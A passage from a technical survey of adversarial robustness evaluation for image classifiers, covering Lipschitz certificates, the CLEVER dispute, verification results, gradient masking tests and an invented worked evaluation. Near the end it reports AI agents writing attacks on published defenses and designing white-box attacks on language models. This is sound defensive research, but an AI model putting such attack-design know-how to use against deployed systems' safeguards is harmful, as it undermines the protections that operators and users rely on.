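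The certified radius cannot exceed R, the radius of the region where the Lipschitz bound L holds. If the margin m is 10 and L is 50 within R = 0.1, m/L is 0.2, but the proof covers only perturbations up to 0.1. Extending the region to R = 0.2 might raise L to 80, which would give a certified radius of 0.125.

A constant factor on the logits cancels, as in the earlier distance estimate. If the region is large enough not to affect the certificate, a margin of 10 and L = 50 give a certificate of 0.2. Dividing all logits by 10 gives a margin of 1 and L = 5, so the certificate is still 0.2. A lower L alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a large margin alone isn't either, because an ordinary network can have a larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one, but its margin can fall to zero over a much shorter distance.

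A factor that varies with the image can change the certificate but can't make it false. In the earlier example of divisive normalization, the plain margin x₁ − x₂ has L = √2, which gives the exact distance of 0.707 at (2, 1). Dividing the margin by 1 + x₁² + x₂² reduces it to 0.167, and the largest gradient norm within 0.707 of the point is about 0.41. The certificate is then 0.167/0.41, also about 0.41. This is correct because it is below the true distance, while the estimate from the gradient at one point, 0.728, was slightly above it.

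### Proven bounds and sampled gradients

The simplest way to prove an upper bound on L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the l2 norm, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, and a ReLU's is 1. The product can be much larger than L. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together the layers leave both inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified distance is a hundredth of what the true constant would give.

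Software errors can invalidate a robustness certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that used power iteration to estimate spectral norms. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, it underestimated the norm as about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which would make the certified radii about 6% too large. The formally verified certifier returns bounds slightly above the true norm.

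Sampling gradients within R is easier, but it can overestimate the safe distance. The largest sampled gradient norm can be smaller than the true maximum in R, and dividing the margin by a smaller norm gives a longer distance.

Hard selection makes this error severe. In the three-unit k-WTA layer at x = 0.499, where the margin is 0.999, the steepest slope at any sample point is 3, which gives an estimated distance of 0.333, but the label changes after x moves by about 0.001. A random sample almost never lands on the jump, and the derivative doesn't exist there. No finite L describes a function with such a jump, though finite differences could reveal the jump.

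Sampling can also miss rare directions in a network without jumps. Soleymani and colleagues found exponential growth with a pair of inputs they constructed, but an estimate based on the random pairs they tested would have missed it.

### Normalization near zero

Smooth normalization has a finite Lipschitz constant only if something keeps the divisor away from zero. Layer normalization usually divides by √(σ² + c), where σ² is the variance of the units and c is a small constant. When the units are almost equal, a small change is multiplied by about 1/√c, which is about 316 for c = 10⁻⁵ and grows without limit as c approaches zero. The constant ρ has a similar role in divisive normalization, where the steepest slope for one unit with n = 2 and γ = 1 is about 0.65/ρ.

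A larger Lipschitz constant L needn't mean that the boundary is closer. Suppose we divide the margin x₁ − x₂ by √(x₁² + x₂² + c). The boundary is still 0.707 from (2, 1), and the new margin there is about 0.447. The gradient norm is largest at the origin, where it equals √2/√c. If we use this value as L, the certified radius at (2, 1), which is the margin divided by L, is about 0.032 for c = 0.01 and 0.0003 for c = 10⁻⁶.

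Restricting the region solves the problem in this example. Within 0.7 of (2, 1), the length of x is at least 1.53, so the gradient norm can't exceed about 0.92 however small c is, and the certificate is at least 0.48. A normalizing layer may therefore have a good bound near a particular image even when its bound over the whole input space is useless, as long as no perturbation in that region makes the divisor very small.

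### The CLEVER dispute

Weng and colleagues had introduced CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, earlier in 2018. It estimates L from sampled gradients in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random points within R of the image, and compute the norm of the gradient of the predicted class's lead over one other class at each.
2. Keep the largest norm, and repeat for many batches.
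3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which becomes the estimate of L.
4. Report min(m/L, R), where m is the lead at the original image.

The samples probably miss the true maximum, and the third step is meant to correct for this. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the method used 100 batches of 200 points, or 20,000 gradients.

Goodfellow objected to CLEVER on the grounds that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his example, a network's inputs first pass through a staircase function that rounds them. CLEVER gives this network a high robustness score because every sampled gradient is almost certainly zero.

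CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz functions, so Goodfellow also gave the version with ramps. The ramps in the illustration cover a fifth of each step, which is too wide to inflate CLEVER's score. If the samples spread over several steps, about 614 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values would be on ramps, each with a slope of five. The gradient's l2 norm would grow by a factor of about √5, which would lower the score.

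Goodfellow's argument needs ramps so narrow that the samples miss them. With 20,000 samples of 3,072 values each, the ramps would have to cover far less than one part in 61 million of each step. Ramps that narrow would be smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers over nearly the whole pixel range, so on a computer they would be jumps again. The example works in exact arithmetic, and the practical difficulty supports Goodfellow's next point, that rounding makes every non-constant function on a digital computer change in jumps. Saturated sigmoids can also produce zero gradients, and CLEVER gives no warning of this.

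Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation, and samples many random points, which should escape small regions with misleading gradients. For operations with no useful derivative, they added BPDA, which replaces the operation with the identity function on the backward pass. They argued that this is fair because CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know which operations their network contains.

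They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a DenseNet-121. The table gives average l2 scores with no preprocessing, with colour values cut from 8 bits to 3, and with JPEG compression. The last row gives the distances the Carlini–Wagner attack found for the same images.

| | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no preprocessing | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
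| CLEVER, 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER, JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

With BPDA, preprocessing lowered the CLEVER scores by 19% to 28%, so the scores did not show a false gain in robustness. They are also below the distances the attack found, as lower bounds should be. But the true distances may be shorter, so this comparison can't show that the scores are below them.

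Using logits doesn't help when the saturated units are inside the network, as in Brendel and Bethge's sigmoid network. Random sampling doesn't help against a staircase or a k-WTA layer either, because their gradients are misleading almost everywhere.

BPDA can also overestimate the distance. Suppose a layer rounds a pixel value x down to a multiple of 0.125, and the margin is the rounded value minus 0.4. At x = 0.501, the rounded value is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. The identity has a slope of 1, so the estimated distance is 0.1. But lowering x by just over 0.001 makes the rounded value 0.375 and the margin negative.

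Goodfellow established that CLEVER doesn't provide a lower bound and can fail without warning. Weng and colleagues showed that an evaluator who has identified the masking layer and has a good substitute for it can get plausible scores again, a possibility Goodfellow had allowed for. A high CLEVER score for a new kind of layer still can't rule out masking, because the score is computed from the gradients that may be masked.

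### Exact verification

A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the label. Interval bound propagation, a fast method, calculates the range of values that each unit can take, layer by layer. It ignores how units depend on each other, so the ranges are often too wide and the proof fails even for a robust image. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the verifier checks each case separately, and the unit is linear in each. Twenty such ReLUs can produce about a million cases. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or an adversarial example, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

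*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column below adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

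| Network | Data and l-infinity budget | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 8/255, the verifier determined true robust accuracy to within 1.34 points. The trade-off is low clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues got similar results at this budget with a seven-layer network, which had 53.69% clean accuracy and 35.84% certified accuracy. Its adversarially trained teacher network had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but almost no certified accuracy. At 2/255, the wide CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost 6 points below the narrower network's, but the upper limit on its robust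 accuracy is higher, so we can't tell which is more robust.

The competition also included a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, with tasks that ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so the model's size alone doesn't show how much anyone can prove about it. *FocusBranch* (2026) provides exact verification for perturbations that change a few pixels by any amount, and reports tests on networks with up to thousands of neurons.

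Verifiers can also have bugs. One set of competition tasks contains planted adversarial examples that PGD has difficulty finding, to catch programs that wrongly declare a network robust. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94.

### Networks with a built-in bound

Another approach is to design a network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network. Under the l2 norm, the difference between two logits can then change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so one forward pass with logit margin m certifies a radius of m/√2. If training doesn't produce large margins, the certified radii are valid but too small to be useful.

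In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to 2 billion parameters. Their network uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and moves features between neighbouring positions instead of using convolutions. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some units and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows certified accuracy at three l2 distances.

| Data | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
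|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

A second ImageNet model of the same size, trained for larger perturbations, had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at an l2 distance of 1. Each row is a lower bound on the true curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, and gradient masking can't inflate that bound.

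These l2 distances are much less demanding than the usual l-infinity budgets. Within an l2 distance of 36/255, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can change each by only 0.65 of a brightness level. For l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, SortNet, a different network with a built-in bound, certified 40.39%, compared with 35.84% for the network trained by Melis and colleagues.

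### Certifying normalization and selection

The strongest certified results mostly avoid the layers that make gradients hard to interpret. LipNeXt's blocks contain no normalization. The competition's small image transformers replace layer normalization with batch normalization, which is affine at test time. *LipShiFT* (2025), a modified vision transformer, uses CenterNorm, whose Lipschitz constant is at most D/(D − 1) for D features, or about 1.01 for 100 features. According to Brau and colleagues, as of October 2026 nobody had certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. Standard attention is also an obstacle because it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

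A verifier can still handle layer normalization by bounding its outputs instead of its slope. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that the d outputs sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one output is z, the others sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1), and |z| is therefore at most √(d − 1). The stabilizing constant c only shrinks the outputs, so the bound holds for any c, however large the slope is.

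Selection doesn't have to produce jumps either. LipShiFT uses the MinMax activation, which sorts pairs of units and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If a pair changes from (1.001, 0.999) to (0.999, 1.001), MinMax outputs 0.999 and 1.001 both times. A winner-take-all layer, which keeps the larger value in place and zeros the other, changes its output from (1.001, 0) to (0, 1.001) and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

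Exact verification could in principle handle k-WTA, because the network is linear for each fixed set of winners and a verifier can check every set, including those across a discontinuity. But whether a unit wins depends on all the other units in its layer, while a ReLU's state depends only on its own input. No published work appears to have certified a deep k-WTA network, or one with divisive normalization, at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation sizes. The clearest guarantees for sparse activations are still for shallow sparse coding models, and they cover l2 distances of at most 0.15 on MNIST.

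## Combining the tests into one evaluation

Without certificates for deep networks with k-WTA or divisive normalization, claims that these layers are robust rest on failed attacks. An evaluator therefore has to test the attacks as well as the network.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) checked 25 CIFAR-10 networks for several of them, and the results show what these signs can miss. The table gives accuracy under attack for five of the networks, at a perturbation size of 8/255 unless stated. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published training methods.

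| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

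**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** PGD can change direction after each step, so if FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck. This sign doesn't appear when the gradient is zero, because both attacks fail equally. It also doesn't appear for the network trained on FGSM examples, where the loss rises briefly along the first gradient and then drops. FGSM's single step therefore fails, but PGD recovers in later steps.

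**Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** This sign appears only if the black-box attack is strong. On Feature Scatter, SPSA beat PGD by only half a point, yet AutoAttack showed that PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 28.5 points.

**Unbounded attacks fail.** With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. Unbounded attacks don't achieve this against Adversarial Interpolation, but they do against Feature Scatter. An attack that succeeds over long distances can still miss adversarial examples close to the image.

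If 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget include an adversarial example, a gradient attack should have found one too. But random search usually fails on masked networks too, because adversarial directions are rare, as they were for Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST network.

If accuracy barely falls as the attack's budget grows, the attack may be failing. Doubling the budget reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 29.5% to 8.0%, but Adversarial Interpolation's only from 73.5% to 70.0%. Accuracy can also fall as the budget grows and still be overestimated, as with the sparse front end.

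### Masking as a matter of degree

The warning signs mostly give yes-or-no answers. Gomes instead looked for a number that would show how badly a network masks its gradients, and tried five metrics:

- the average length of the input gradient
- the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD produce
- the cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive steps
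- the error of a linear approximation to the predicted class's logit
- the cosine similarity between a gradient at the image and one at the boundary point that DeepFool finds

A good metric should predict how far accuracy drops when AutoAttack replaces FGSM. The two metrics based on PGD's direction did this best, and the one based on DeepFool did worst.

| Network | Gradient length | FGSM–PGD similarity | Similarity of successive PGD perturbations |
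|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 0.742 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The ordinary network scored as low on FGSM–PGD similarity as the one trained on FGSM examples, although PGD broke both completely. A low score therefore means the gradient changes direction quickly near the image, which doesn't always stop an attack. The metric was more useful among published defenses, where the two that misled PGD scored 0.45 and 0.48 and the other nine scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Gomes advises comparing a network only with a robust one of the same architecture.

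Gradient length is a poor guide to robustness for the layers discussed here. It was largest in the network trained on FGSM examples, but saturation and rescaled logits can make it tiny. The cosine metrics don't depend on gradient length, but they are undefined if the gradient is exactly zero.

### Replacing the gradient with noise

Replacing a layer's gradient with a random vector tests whether the gradient helps the attack at all. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied defenses that compress and reconstruct each ImageNet image before a classifier labels it. They ran 400 steps of PGD through one of these defenses, Hyperprior, which compresses images with a neural network, and then repeated the attack with a random vector in place of Hyperprior's gradient. The last column shows their strongest adaptive attack, which took only ten steps. At 4/255 and 8/255, that attack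 was BPDA with a second network that imitates Hyperprior on the backward pass.

| Budget | Real gradient | Random gradient | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 78.92% | 79.22% | 0.98% |
| 8/255 | 79.18% | 78.74% | 0.02% |
| 16/255 | 77.84% | 76.58% | 0.00% |

Hyperprior's real gradient was no more useful than noise, so PGD's failure was not evidence of robustness. This conclusion depends on the adaptive attack, because real and random gradients would also perform equally if no adversarial examples existed within the budget. Outperforming random gradients doesn't show that a network is robust either, because a gradient can be better than noise and still miss most adversarial examples.

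Räber and colleagues found a different pattern with CRDR, a compression model that can add realistic detail to its output. At 4/255, ten steps of PGD with the real gradient left 35.88% accuracy, while BPDA with an imitation network left 47.62%. They conclude that realism, not masking, makes this defense hard to attack. The real gradient was clearly useful, but ten steps were too few, since accuracy in a test on 5,000 images fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 19.22% after 400. The loss surface was also much more uneven than the bare classifier's, so some masking probably remains.

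### AutoAttack and a misleading front end

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss. The third is Croce and Hein's boundary attack, and the fourth is Square, which uses only queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and got lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

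AutoAttack is a good baseline because its attacks have different weaknesses, but it doesn't adapt to a particular defense. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* shows how much this limitation can matter. The researchers placed a small, fully differentiable denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained only the denoising network for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate.

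They also tested ensembles that pick one of three such networks at random on each run. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AutoAttack column leaves out Square for the single network but includes Square and averaged gradients for the ensemble.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
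| Three ResNet-18s, random choice | 92% | 2% | – | 76% | – |
| Three with front ends, random choice | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 3% |

Square revealed the masking in the single network, so the full AutoAttack, which includes Square, would have revealed it too. But Square failed against the random ensemble, even without front ends, because the scores changed between queries. The combination looked robust to both kinds of attack because the front ends stopped the gradient attacks and the randomness stopped Square.

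BPDA with the identity and a transfer attack on the classifier alone both broke the ensemble because each front end returned almost the same image it received. In the most extreme case, with classifiers that had some adversarial training, the ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the transfer attack. The best model on RobustBench at the time scored 71.1% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness and suggests a version for random models. But that version contains only gradient attacks, which these front ends were particularly good at misleading.

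### Checking whether the attack works

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in the attack itself. Their six indicators each come with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use BPDA, or attack the logits |
| The loss changes sharply within a tiny distance | Average over nearby points or random draws |
| The attack found an adversarial example but didn't return it | Return the best point visited |
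| The loss was still improving during the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the target | Use a better substitute or loss |
| An attack with no limit fails | Change the loss |

An evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, the next three afterwards, and the last if the attack still fails. On 100 images, this procedure reduced a defensively distilled network's accuracy from 95% to 1%, and a k-WTA network's from 67% to 9%. Two indicators remained active for k-WTA, correctly suggesting that a stronger attack was possible. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced k-WTA's accuracy to almost zero using ten times as many nearby points per step.

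The last indicator can be hard to interpret. It flagged all six published robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with AutoAttack's versions of PGD. One of these defenses also appears in Gomes's study, where PGD with no limit reduced its accuracy to zero. The flag may therefore reflect the choice of attack more than the network. Pintor and colleagues also caution that an evaluation that triggers no indicators can still miss a stronger attack.

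*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* takes a more direct approach, which is to plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them:

1. Keep all the network's layers except the last.
2. Draw random points around a test image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly, with the original image in the inner group. Scale its weights so that the logits have their usual range.
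4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network.

Every point at the edge is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. The test suits suspect layers inside a network because it leaves them in place. The evaluator also tries random search with a similar number of queries. If random search does as well as the attack, the test is too easy.

The researchers set the pass mark at 95%, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed the test. One attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. Its code let batch normalization's statistics change during the attack. Holding those statistics constant and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

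Two flawed evaluations still passed. In one, the attack worked but aimed away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the test was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

### Automated evaluation

*Auto-ART* automates part of this work by screening networks for gradient masking before it runs compute-intensive attacks. It reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask gradients, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked networks it missed.

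AI agents can also write the attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the code of a published defense and counts the agent's attack as successful if it at least halves the defense's accuracy. The agent first has to run the defense correctly, then make it differentiable, then attack it with FGSM and finally with PGD. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of 51 implementations, respectively.

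Masked gradients were a major obstacle for the agent. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable operation's gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which ran without errors but gave the attack no useful direction. When a misleading gradient stopped PGD, the agent never found the right fix. An agent's failure to break a model is therefore weak evidence of robustness, particularly for the layers discussed here.

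Results improved quickly. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of defenses that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. In *Claudini* (2026), white-box attacks that agents designed against language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The researchers propose this kind of search as a minimum standard for testing defenses.

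### An example evaluation

Suppose a new layer divides each unit's response by 1 plus the mean response of nearby units, then sets any result below 0.2 to zero. A ResNet-18 with this layer scores 88% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 61% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. These figures and those below are invented.

The evaluator then removes the layer from a copy of the network, keeping the weights fixed. Deleting the divisor would greatly enlarge the inputs to later layers, so the evaluator replaces it with its average value and switches off the threshold. The copy gives the same label as the original on 96% of clean images and 93% of randomly perturbed ones. PGD on the copy produces images that reduce the original's accuracy to 24%, so the 61% figure was at least 37 points too high. If the copy had classified clean images badly, this step would have shown only that the later layers depend on the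 missing one.

The evaluator trains control networks without the layer, using the same data and schedule, from several random initializations. They score 92% on clean images, 6% under PGD at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255. The smaller budget matters because a comparison at 8/255 alone could hide a modest improvement.

To repair the gradient, the evaluator uses a soft step for the threshold and treats the divisor as a constant on the backward pass. The attack lowers the logit margin, using enough steps and restarts that adding more makes no difference. Accuracy under this attack is 11% at 8/255. The attack also finds 98% of planted adversarial examples, compared with 31% for the original attack. Replacing the layer's repaired gradient with random noise raises accuracy to 84%, so the repaired gradient helps the attack.

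Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, leaves 16% accuracy after 10,000 queries. Only 9% of images survive Square and all the earlier attacks. Square found few examples that the repaired attack had missed, so there is probably little masking left. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the same attacks leave 58% accuracy.

The evaluator shortens every successful perturbation to get an upper bound on the l-infinity distance to the decision boundary. The median upper bound is 2.6/255 with the layer and 0.9/255 for the controls. A verifier that considers each threshold both on and off certifies a median lower bound of 0.4/255 with the layer. That lower bound would have to exceed 0.9/255 to prove that the median boundary distance is longer with the layer than for the controls.

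The network with the layer is probably somewhat more robust than the controls, but most of the original 61% came from masked gradients. Other results would have supported different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The repaired attack reduces accuracy to the controls' level at every budget | The layer adds no measurable robustness |
| Repaired, transfer and query attacks all level off well above the controls, and the attacks find planted examples | The boundary is probably farther away |
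| The copy without the layer is also more robust than the controls | Training with the layer probably moved the boundary, and the network may not need the layer at test time |
| A query or transfer attack breaks many images that the repaired attack can't | The gradient is still masked and needs a better repair |
| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps, restarts or queries | The current figure is only an upper limit |
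| The certified median distance with the layer exceeds the controls' median attack distance | The median boundary distance is provably longer |
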